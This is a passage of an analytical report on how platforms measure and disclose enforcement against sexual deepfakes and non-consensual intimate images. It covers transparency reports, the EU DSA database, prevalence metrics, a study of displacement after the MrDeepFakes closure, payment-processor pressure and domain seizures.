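Meta's category leaves out its separate policy on sexual exploitation, which bans NCII. The figures include explicit fakes that Meta deletes as nudity, but apparently not those it deletes as NCII.

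X's *Global Transparency Report* counts posts "removed or labeled" together. X labels some posts whose reach it limits, so the total may include demotions, but outsiders cannot tell how many.

X says it removed or labelled 143,813 posts for non-consensual nudity in the second half of 2024, down from 156,498 in the first half. In the same year, it left up all 25 test images that researchers reported as non-consensual nudity. X received 76,392 reports of such images in the second half, far fewer than the number of posts it acted on. Either it found many of the posts itself or one report often led to several removals, so the total doesn't show how many reports went unanswered.

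Reddit received 137,536 reports in its reporting period and acted on 49.7% of them. The rest could be reports of harmless pictures, duplicate reports or reports of fakes that a moderator failed to recognise, and the percentage doesn't show how many were of each kind.

When Harlan and colleagues published their review in June 2026, X's latest global report still didn't cover the images Grok made around the end of 2025.

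### Why a removal count can't show success

A removal count depends on how much abuse people upload, how much of it the platform finds and how broadly the platform defines it. If people upload 1,250 fakes and a platform removes 80% of them, it reports 1,000 removals and misses 250. If people upload 10,000 and it removes 10%, it also reports 1,000 removals but misses 9,000.

Counts often rise for reasons other than an increase in abuse. Patreon's *Transparency Report 2026* (2026) attributes part of the growth in its moderation figures to better detection, including its use of StopNCII's hashes. TikTok removed about 112 million items in the EU in the second half of 2025, but Global Dating Insights' *TikTok* notes that the total included comments for the first time.

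Meta removed over 344,000 adverts for nudification apps between November 2025 and January 2026 and sent cease-and-desist letters to 46 companies, according to its *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026). The number of removals may reflect better detection, or advertisers may have bought more of these adverts. It also doesn't show how many people saw the adverts before Meta removed them.

In an invented example, over the same six months, two platforms remove the same number of deepfakes and each gets 10 billion views across all its content.

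| | Platform A | Platform B |
|---|---|---|
| Fakes uploaded | 1,200 | 3,000 |
| Fakes removed | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Average views before removal | 200 | 2,000 |
| Fakes missed | 200 | 2,000 |
| Average views of each missed fake | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Total views of fakes | 400,000 | 4,000,000 |
| Share of all views | 0.004% | 0.04% |

If both companies published only their removals, they would look equally good, although people saw ten times as many fakes on Platform B.

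### Prevalence

The last row of the example is prevalence, the estimated share of all views that go to content of a given kind. Unlike a removal count, it includes items the platform missed. Meta and Snap publish it only for broad categories. Snap's *Transparency Report* (2026) puts sexual content that broke its rules at 0.00514% of views in the second half of 2025, or about one view in 19,500.

Companies estimate prevalence by labelling a sample of content, so the estimate can change when the labelling does. On Instagram, the estimated prevalence of adult nudity rose from 0.06–0.07% to 0.09–0.11% at the end of 2025. Meta attributed the increase to better reviewer training and changes in how reviewers worked.

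On Facebook, the figure fell from 0.10–0.11% at the end of 2025 to 0.07–0.08% in the second quarter of 2026. Meta credits large language models, which it used to find posts that its enforcement had been missing. That may well be right, but some of the fall may come from a change in how Meta measures prevalence. In March it said that it was starting to use AI for this too, and that its next reports would reflect the change.

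Sexual deepfakes are hard to measure by sampling views at random. If one view in a million goes to a deepfake, a random sample of 100,000 views has about a 90% chance of containing none. Reviewers also have to judge whether the person shown consented, so they would mistake some deepfakes for ordinary adult content. A company could take a larger sample from the posts most likely to be abusive, such as those users reported, and then weight the results to correct for the oversampling.

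Prevalence also gives very little weight to fakes of private people. Suppose 40 classmates look at the fake of the woman in the bedroom picture. On a platform with 10 billion views, 2,500 pictures like hers would raise prevalence by 0.001 of a percentage point, the same as one celebrity fake with 100,000 views.

### Time to action and views before action

Snap reports a median of one minute between detecting a violation and taking final action, for sexual content and for most other categories. It measures from when its software flags the item or a user reports it, so a fake posted on Monday, reported on Saturday and deleted a minute later has a time to action of one minute.

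Time since upload would be a better measure, but the number of views before action would be better still, because fakes spread at different speeds. A platform can look up the views of each post it removed, without sampling. TikTok's figure for videos removed before anyone viewed them comes close, but it doesn't show how many views the other removed videos received. Views before action leave out the fakes that a platform never found, so a good report would also give prevalence.

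Meta estimates that about 91% of its enforcement actions on Facebook were correct at the end of June 2026, so roughly one in eleven was wrong. For late 2025, it reported that it had wrongly removed less than 0.1% of everything people posted. The second error rate is far lower mainly because Meta divides by all posts, and it took no action on nearly all of them.

Harlan and colleagues point out that users appealed 894,000 of Meta's decisions on adult nudity in the last quarter of 2025, and that Meta restored 750,000 items. These figures don't mean that 84% of appeals succeeded, because Meta also restores posts that nobody appealed, and a bug briefly more than doubled its wrongful removals that quarter.

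### Europe's database of decisions

Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a platform that restricts a post must give the user a "statement of reasons" and send a copy, without personal data, to a public database. Before the database opened in September 2023, researchers mostly depended on totals covering six months or more, according to *Automated Transparency* (2024). The database lets them examine individual decisions.

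The European Commission's *API and Schema*, the technical guide for platforms, lists what each statement can contain. The platform picks one or more restrictions, such as removing the item, disabling access to it, demoting it, limiting it to adults or labelling it. The platform also says whether the item broke the law or the platform's own rules. Demotion has its own code, so in principle outsiders can use the database to see demotions, which none of the six companies' global reports shows.

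The platform also has to choose a category, and the ones meant for NCII are "Cyber violence" and "Cyber violence against women". Lists that predate the rule change, such as one from the investment platform eToro (2025), had a "Non-consensual behaviour" category instead. Anyone comparing years has to match the old names to the new ones.

Within the category, a platform can add keywords. Two of them matter here, and each also has a version for material directed against women:

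- "Non-consensual (intimate) material sharing, including (image-based) sexual abuse"
- "Non-consensual sharing of material containing deepfake or similar technology", where the technology uses another person's features

Both exclude images of children, which have their own keywords.

These keywords would give an unreliable count of sexual deepfakes. The deepfake keyword isn't specific to sexual content, so it could also cover a fake video of a politician recommending an investment. Platforms can attach both keywords to one item, so adding the two totals could count the same fake twice. The keyword field is also optional, so platforms can leave it blank. A platform that deletes the classmate's picture could file it under "Other violation of provider's terms and conditions" with the keyword "Nudity", and a search for either deepfake keyword would miss it. That catch-all category was the most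 common one in the database in the summer of 2026.

By 23 August 2026 the European Commission's *DSA Transparency Database* showed 3.71 billion statements from 365 platforms over six months. The most common restrictions were disabling access, removal and "other". Demotion wasn't in the top three, though some platforms may log it as "other".

*Trading nuance for scale?* reports that the database received 439 million statements in its first four months, about 110 million a month. The monthly rate has since risen more than fivefold. This doesn't show that people are posting five times as much abuse, because smaller platforms have had to file since February 2024 and a few marketplaces dominate the totals, according to *EU DSA*, an independent tally. Google Shopping alone delists hundreds of millions of products a month.

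### The first reports in a standard format

The Digital Services Act also requires periodic reports. Each company chose its own layout until recently, but the European Commission now prescribes a template. The largest platforms fill it in twice a year, and the first reports using it, covering July to December 2025, were due by the end of February 2026.

Snap's *Den Europæiske Union DSA-gennemsigtighedsrapport* (2026), the Danish page for its EU report, lists the template's eleven sheets by name. They include sheets for users' notices, the platform's own actions, appeals, automation, staff and user numbers, but none for views.

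The new format made it possible to compare the reports with the database by computer. *Disarranged Harmonization of Transparency Reporting by Social Media Platforms* (Trujillo, Tessa and Cresci, 2026) compares them for eight platforms, which had filed 630 million statements in the half-year. The table shows actions that platforms took on their own initiative for breaches of their own rules, and its two columns should match.

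| Platform | In the database (millions) | In the company's report (millions) |
|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 183.87 | 171.81 |
| Instagram | 53.09 | 55.92 |
| Pinterest | 168.57 | 184.34 |
| TikTok | 169.18 | 258.69 |
| YouTube, excluding adverts | 0.17 | 29.95 |
| Snapchat | 0.69 | 19.79 |
| LinkedIn | 0.15 | 4.01 |
| X | None | 20.87 |

Trujillo and colleagues caution that one can't tell from a mismatch what caused it or which figure is right. For Snapchat, Snap's global report lists 727,766 actions after automated detection in the whole of Europe, close to the database's figure, and 3.6 million worldwide. Snap's EU report lists 19.79 million, more than five times that worldwide total, so Snap must be counting something different there.

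X files statements only for illegal content that someone has reported, so the database has no record of deepfakes that X deletes for breaking its own ban on non-consensual nudity.

The database is no better for counting AI-made images. X marked almost all of its roughly 218,000 statements as "synthetic media", while TikTok never used that label. Taken literally, this would mean that nearly everything X restricted was AI-made and nothing TikTok restricted was, although TikTok says it has labelled billions of AI videos. X also reported handling almost every item manually on the day it was created, which the researchers call implausible.

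Each statement includes the dates of the content and the decision, so outsiders could work out how long fakes stayed up if platforms filled in the dates correctly. Even correct dates are too coarse for posts that get most of their views within a day.

In the template, platforms also report how accurate their automated moderation is, including its recall, the share of abusive items that it catches. Across all kinds of content, X reported 99%, TikTok 94%, Facebook 52% and YouTube 0.15%. YouTube's figure for adverts was 99.96%. Its software is unlikely to miss nearly everything in ordinary videos and almost nothing in adverts, so the companies are probably calculating recall in different ways. Facebook's 52% may reflect stricter measurement rather than worse detection.

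Even the user numbers are doubtful. YouTube reported 47 million monthly users in the Netherlands, which has 18 million residents.

The researchers suggest clearer definitions, a separate marker for AI-made items and automatic checks that reject a faulty report before a company publishes it. The first two are more useful for deepfakes, because an automatic check can confirm that a company has filled in a field but not whether X's 218,000 items were really synthetic. Earlier audits found similar problems, and *When Transparency Falls Short* (2026) reports that many of them persist.

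### Why platforms hold back detail

Privacy is a good reason to hold back some details. A database entry recording that a platform removed a sexual deepfake in Luxembourgish on a particular day could let people in a small town work out who it showed. The Commission forbids personal data in the statements, but platforms could still include some by mistake in a free-text field of up to 5,000 characters.

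Privacy is a much weaker reason for withholding totals. Publishing "12,000 confirmed deepfakes, with a median of 90 views before removal" reveals nothing about any of the women. If a country has only a few cases, a company could report "fewer than ten", as statistical agencies often do.

Companies also have reason to worry that abusers will learn from what they publish. According to notes from Better Internet for Kids (2026), an EU programme for children's online safety, someone at a March 2026 meeting with Snap asked whether telling offenders what they had done wrong would help them avoid being caught next time. Snap replied that its explanations were mainly for people who hadn't realised they were breaking the rules.

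Platforms could publish how many people saw a fake before it came down without helping anyone who plans to post another, though it is reasonable to worry about disclosing the scores at which software acts or the signals it looks for.

A company may also avoid publishing figures because honest ones could make it look bad, though it is less likely to mention this reason. The first platform to look hard for sexual deepfakes and publish the result would probably seem to have more of them than its rivals. A regulator could remove that disadvantage by requiring the same figures from every platform, but the TAKE IT DOWN Act doesn't require platforms to report on NCII. Harlan and colleagues think the threat of FTC lawsuits may encourage platforms to keep better records, but platforms wouldn't have to publish them.

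### What a useful report would contain

Harlan and colleagues ask platforms to report NCII as its own category, split into real and AI-made images, with removal rates, appeal outcomes and the number of accounts suspended. Because some reports may be false, they also want platforms to publish how many turned out not to concern NCII.

To show whether ranking helps, a report would need a few more figures:

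1. How many views each confirmed image had before the platform first acted, and how many it got afterwards. Medians would hide the worst cases, so the company should also publish the figure for the most-viewed tenth.
2. How long the image had been up, counted from upload.
3. How many reports came from the person shown or someone acting for her, and how the platform's speed compared with reports from bystanders.
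4. What became of the posts that the platform demoted on suspicion.

No company in the first table publishes how many demoted posts are left without a decision. Suppose a platform demoted 5,000 suspected deepfakes, and reviewers later removed 1,500 and restored 2,000. The other 1,500 would still be online at reduced reach, and nobody would have decided whether the women in them consented. Demotion would be working as a temporary hold if that number were small, but a large number would mean the platform was demoting posts instead of deciding whether to remove them.

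Outsiders would still need a way to check the figures. According to Shultz, advertisers entered made-up or unverifiable information in the legally required fields for who had paid for thousands of Facebook adverts for nudification apps shown in the EU. In Singapore and Taiwan, which have their own rules, the same fields contained genuine details, and most of the advertisers turned out to be in Southeast Asia.

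*Improving Regulatory Oversight in Online Content Moderation* (2025) proposes comparing companies' reports with the database and their internal records. For sexual deepfakes, an auditor could draw a few hundred removed images at random from a platform's logs and check when each was posted, who reported it and how many people saw it before its removal.

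## What happened when a large deepfake site closed

Each company's figures cover only its own services, so they can't show whether deepfakes that disappear from one site turn up on another. Researchers got a chance to study this in spring 2025, when the US House of Representatives passed the TAKE IT DOWN Act on 28 April and MrDeepFakes, one of the largest sexual deepfake sites, shut down on 5 May.

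MrDeepFakes grew out of Reddit's 2018 ban of a forum where people shared sexual deepfakes, and launched a week after the ban. Over the next seven years it collected almost 49,000 posts, and 1,880 people contributed images or videos. Its operators said they were closing because a "critical service provider" had withdrawn for good. It isn't clear why the provider left. The vote may have worried it, but Cole (2026) reported in *New York Seizes 12 Celebrity Deepfake Websites* that the closure followed an investigation by the Canadian broadcaster CBC, Der Spiegel and Bellingcat.

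*Deepfake Pornography is Resilient to Regulatory and Platform Shocks*, by Alejandro Cuevas and Manoel Horta Ribeiro of Princeton University, examines whether the two events shrank the trade or moved it. They counted posts on three other sites from November 2024 to September 2025, and withheld the names of two to avoid sending visitors there. The unnamed sites are a large forum with a section for fakes of well-known people and a picture site where uploaders tag their own posts. The third is 4chan, an anonymous message board, where they followed a board for sexual requests. They read 1,000 opening posts on that board and found that 86% asked for a sexual deepfake. Most of these requests seemed to target private people, often described as girlfriends, wives, colleagues or classmates.

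### Forecasting what would have happened anyway

The researchers used a method called synthetic control to estimate how busy these sections would have been without the two events. It builds a stand-in for the affected section from sections that the events shouldn't have affected, in this case other sexual sections of the same site, such as amateur pictures. Software finds the mix of those sections that best matches the fakes section's past activity and uses the same mix to forecast its later activity.

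For example, suppose that until April, 60% of section X's weekly post count plus 40% of section Y's had closely matched the fakes section's. If X then gets 130 posts in a week and Y gets 80, the forecast for the fakes section is 110. If it actually gets 150, the gap is 40.

To check whether a gap was more than noise, the researchers ran the same test on each comparison section, as if the events had affected it instead. They then ranked the sections by how much worse the forecast became after April. If the rankings were random, a given section would come first out of 27 only once in 27 times, so the p-value for ranking first is 0.037.

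| Section | Posts a week over the whole period (roughly) | Average weekly gap after the vote | Rank | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First site, fakes | 1,500 | +737 | 1st of 27 | 0.037 |
| Second site, "AI-generated" tag | 900 | +103 | 1st of 51 | 0.020 |
| Second site, "Fakes" tag | 200 | +17 | 23rd of 43 | 0.535 |
| Second site, "Celebrities" tag | 500 | −65 | 8th of 48 | 0.167 |
| 4chan, request board | 10,000 | +3,294 | 1st of 10 | 0.100 |

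The first site also gained about 111 more newly active contributors (people who hadn't posted for two months) a week than forecast. The second site gained about 11 a week under its AI tag.

The 4chan result is weaker evidence than its size suggests. Only nine comparison boards were usable, so even ranking first gives a p-value of 0.100, the lowest the test allowed. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro mark the result as significant because it reached that minimum, but chance alone would produce it one time in ten.

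The extra posts on 4chan don't represent an equal number of new images either, because the count covers every post on the board, including requests that nobody answered. *It Takes a Forum* examined a long-running series of threads devoted to these images on 4chan's general board and found that only 983 of 26,523 requests, or 3.7%, got a reply with an image or a tool. The study's software probably missed some replies, but most requests seem to have gone unfulfilled.

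### Other explanations for the rise

The results make it unlikely that the vote and the closure reduced activity on these three sites. It is much less certain that they caused the increases.

Posts in the first site's fakes section began to exceed the forecast in mid-March, about seven weeks before MrDeepFakes closed. Users may have anticipated the law, since the Senate had already passed the bill. The researchers reran the test from 16 March, a British deadline for sites to assess their risks, and the gap between actual and forecast posts grew slightly, to 763 a week. This strengthens the evidence for an increase but doesn't show what caused it.

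A year of improving AI tools could have caused the same increase in fakes as people arriving from the closed site. The method assumes that the fakes section and its stand-in would have kept moving together if the site had stayed open, but a better image generator leads to more fakes without leading to more amateur photographs.

The second site's results fit this explanation. The "AI-generated" tag rose, but it also covers pictures of people who don't exist. The "Fakes" tag, for images altered to look like somebody else, did not change significantly. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro suggest that uploaders may instead have stopped using the "Fakes" and "Celebrities" tags to avoid attention.

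An outage took all of 4chan down from 14 to 25 April, ending three days before the vote. People catching up on requests could explain a few busy weeks, but that explanation seems less likely for a rise that lasted for months. The outage also affected the comparison boards.

Even if the events caused the increases, the researchers can't tell which one was responsible, because the events happened a week apart and the study treats them as one. This matters because a new law and a closed site would lead to different policy conclusions. The data also end in September 2025, almost eight months before platforms had to start removing images on request, so they can't show how well that requirement works. The first site seems to ignore removal requests anyway, and its records point to Belize.

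### Moving house or growing

Displacement of MrDeepFakes users to other sites is too small to explain the growth there. MrDeepFakes had almost 49,000 posts over seven years, or about 134 a week, while the first site alone gained 737 a week above its forecast. Over the 23 weeks after the vote, that site also gained about 2,550 newly active contributors above its forecast, more than the 1,880 people who had ever contributed to MrDeepFakes.

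These comparisons are rough. MrDeepFakes was probably busier than average towards the end, some contributors may be counted twice, and people who had only browsed MrDeepFakes may have started posting elsewhere after it closed. Even so, its former uploaders probably account for only a minority of the increase. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro also describe "clear net growth" beyond displacement.

This also makes it harder to call the closure a failure. If the trade was already growing quickly, posts would have risen even if MrDeepFakes had stayed open, and might have risen more.

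### Payment firms and Civitai

A payment company can threaten a site's income without waiting for a court or a regulator. In May 2025 Civitai, a site where people share AI image models and pictures, banned models built to reproduce real people's likenesses. *Video Deepfake Abuse* (Kamachee, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that the ban followed new regulations and pressure from payment processors. Users then saved more than 5,000 of these models and uploaded them to another model site, which took nearly five months to remove some of them.

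Civitai's earlier rules had been weaker and poorly enforced. Ghosh, DeVerna and Menczer (2026), in *A Marketplace for AI-Generated Adult Content and Deepfakes*, studied 4,847 requests in which Civitai users offered payment for pictures or AI models between October 2023 and January 2025. Of these, 323 were for depictions of a real person, and 289 of those were of a woman.

Civitai put a notice on many of these requests saying that only non-explicit, non-commercial images were allowed and that the person shown could ask for the request to be removed. The notice appeared on 85.6% of the 299 non-explicit requests but only 58.3% of the 24 explicit ones. With so few explicit requests, the true rate for them could plausibly be anywhere from about 39% to 76%, but the notice seems to have been missing more often from explicit requests, where it mattered most. Civitai banned all requests for images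 of real people in August 2024, but some kept appearing.

The small sums may help explain the poor enforcement. Requests paid $5 or $6 on average, so all 323 would have been worth less than $2,000, though some users also paid each other unofficially. Civitai had little to gain from these requests, but it also had little reason to police them until payment firms took an interest. A processor that threatens to cut off card payments gives a platform a much stronger reason to act, because the whole business is at risk. The marketplace data end four months before the wider ban, so they can't show whether the pressure worked.

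Civitai's ban also complicates the displacement study because it came in the same month as the MrDeepFakes closure. Some people who could no longer find a model of a particular woman may have gone to 4chan to ask for pictures instead. *It Takes a Forum* reports a brief spike in mentions of tools on 4chan in July and August 2025 and interprets it as possible displacement from Civitai. But its data begin on 9 June, after the ban, so they don't show how common such mentions were before the ban.

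Pressure through payment companies does little against a site that doesn't need card payments. The Institute for Strategic Dialogue found that many nudification sites display familiar card logos but send the money through cryptocurrency intermediaries. Much of the material on the three sites in the displacement study is free, and many people who answer requests on 4chan don't seem to do it for money.

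### What piracy research suggests

Search engines have more experience of demoting pirated films and music than sexual deepfakes. Kamachee and colleagues cite a 2023 review which concluded that removing links to pirated material from search results raised legal sales by 11% to 14%. They also cite a 2017 article which concluded that demoting piracy sites moved users towards legal sources. People could still find pirated copies with enough effort, but many users didn't make that effort.

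The comparison with deepfakes is imperfect because someone who can't find a free copy of a film can pay for it, but there is no legal version of a deepfake of an actress. Without that option, some people would search harder and others would give up. Film sales figures don't count people who gave up without buying, so they may understate how much demotion reduces piracy.

Kamachee and colleagues expect small obstacles to help against deepfakes because many of the people who make them are teenagers with little technical skill. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro are more doubtful because illegal marketplaces on the dark web have kept growing although they are hard to find and use. Both could be right, since Google's demotion of deepfake sites in search results probably deters curious teenagers more than regular buyers of illegal goods.

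### The domain seizures of 2026

In June 2026, US authorities seized two domains that published sexual deepfakes of famous women. It was the first domain seizure under the TAKE IT DOWN Act, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *United States Seizes Domain Names Publishing Nude Digital Forgeries of Famous Women*. Italian police had reported the site, and French police arrested a man in Nice.

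Seizing a domain sends visitors to a police notice, but an operator who still has the files can put them up under another domain, so the arrest may matter more than the seizure.

In September Manhattan prosecutors seized 12 more domains, whose sites had used images of about 1,200 people. The Manhattan District Attorney's Office promised to keep watching in case the sites returned under different domains (*Manhattan D.A.’s Office Seizes Domains Of 12 Illegal Websites*, 2026). The case began with one woman's complaint, and prosecutors had charged nobody when they announced it (Lane, *Manhattan DA seizes 12 deepfake porn sites*, 2026). Closing 12 sites through one complaint compares very well with reporting or hashing images one at a time. In October the U.S. Department of Justice announced the seizure of two more sites over child sexual abuse material and NCII (*International law enforcement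 operation leads to seizure of websites*, 2026).

The district attorney, Alvin Bragg, acknowledged that many more sites were still running. Researchers at Lancaster University and Dartmouth College had found 38 sites dedicated to sexual deepfakes in February and March 2026, according to Novaknown's *Cloudflare, Google and Proton Helped Keep 38 Deepfake-Abuse Sites Running* (2026). When they searched Google for the sites' own names and addresses, 34 of the 38 appeared in the first two pages of results. These searches don't show what comes up when someone searches for a woman's name.

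The same study suggests that a few companies could disrupt most of these sites. Cloudflare, which helps websites handle their traffic, provided 34 of the 39 services the researchers identified as directing visitors from a typed address to a site. The end of MrDeepFakes shows that losing one provider can close a site. But if Cloudflare withdrew all 34 services, some sites would find a replacement, perhaps in a country where US prosecutors have less influence.

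### Fewer posts or fewer viewers

The displacement study counts posts and contributors, but what matters more to the women shown is how many people see the images.

The site seized in June offers a rare audience figure. French investigators counted 4 million views a month and 200,000 user accounts, according to TechSpot's *Justice Department seizes websites that published deepfake nudes of famous women* (2026). Suppose, for illustration, that rival sites also had 4 million views a month between them, and that their posts rose by half after the seizure. That rise could go with very different audiences:

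| Monthly views | Before | After, if a quarter of the viewers move | After, if all of them move and the audience grows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Seized site | 4 million | 0 | 0 |
| Rival sites | 4 million | 5 million | 8.5 million |
| Total | 8 million | 5 million | 8.5 million |

A researcher who counted only posts on the rival sites would see the same increase in both cases and might call both displacement, even though views of these images have fallen by more than a third in one of them.

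The first case seems more likely, at least for a while. Uploaders are a small, committed group with a strong reason to find a new site, while many viewers probably came out of curiosity or through a search result. Indicator's *Nonconsensual nude generators had another banner year* (2025) counted the end of MrDeepFakes as progress in limiting the spread of these images. It also reported that ten leading nudification sites drew more than 10 million visits in October 2025, so plenty of demand for the tools evidently remained after the gallery closed.

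The best evidence that audiences move elsewhere when a site closes comes from sex advertising. In 2018 two large advertising sites shut down after Congress passed laws against online sex trafficking. Cuevas and Horta Ribeiro cite a study which found that offshore sites had significantly more adverts and visitors within months. But people who buy or sell sex through adverts need a working site, unlike someone idly looking at fakes of actresses.

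Researchers could test this for the June and September seizures by comparing estimated visits to the seized sites and their rivals before and after. Web traffic companies already publish such estimates for nudification sites, but they are less reliable for small sites and would not include messages in private groups.

Even if total views fell, a closure could still harm private women if it sent a few hundred people to 4chan to request fakes of their classmates. The displacement study can't show whether this happened, because nobody knows whether the people on the request board came from MrDeepFakes.

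Google may also find the new locations harder to demote than a specialist site like MrDeepFakes. On the first site in the displacement study, fakes made up only about 7% of posts in the sections examined, so demoting the whole site would also demote about 13 other posts for each fake. Some of those posts are probably stolen from paid accounts, so demoting the site may do less harm than that ratio suggests.
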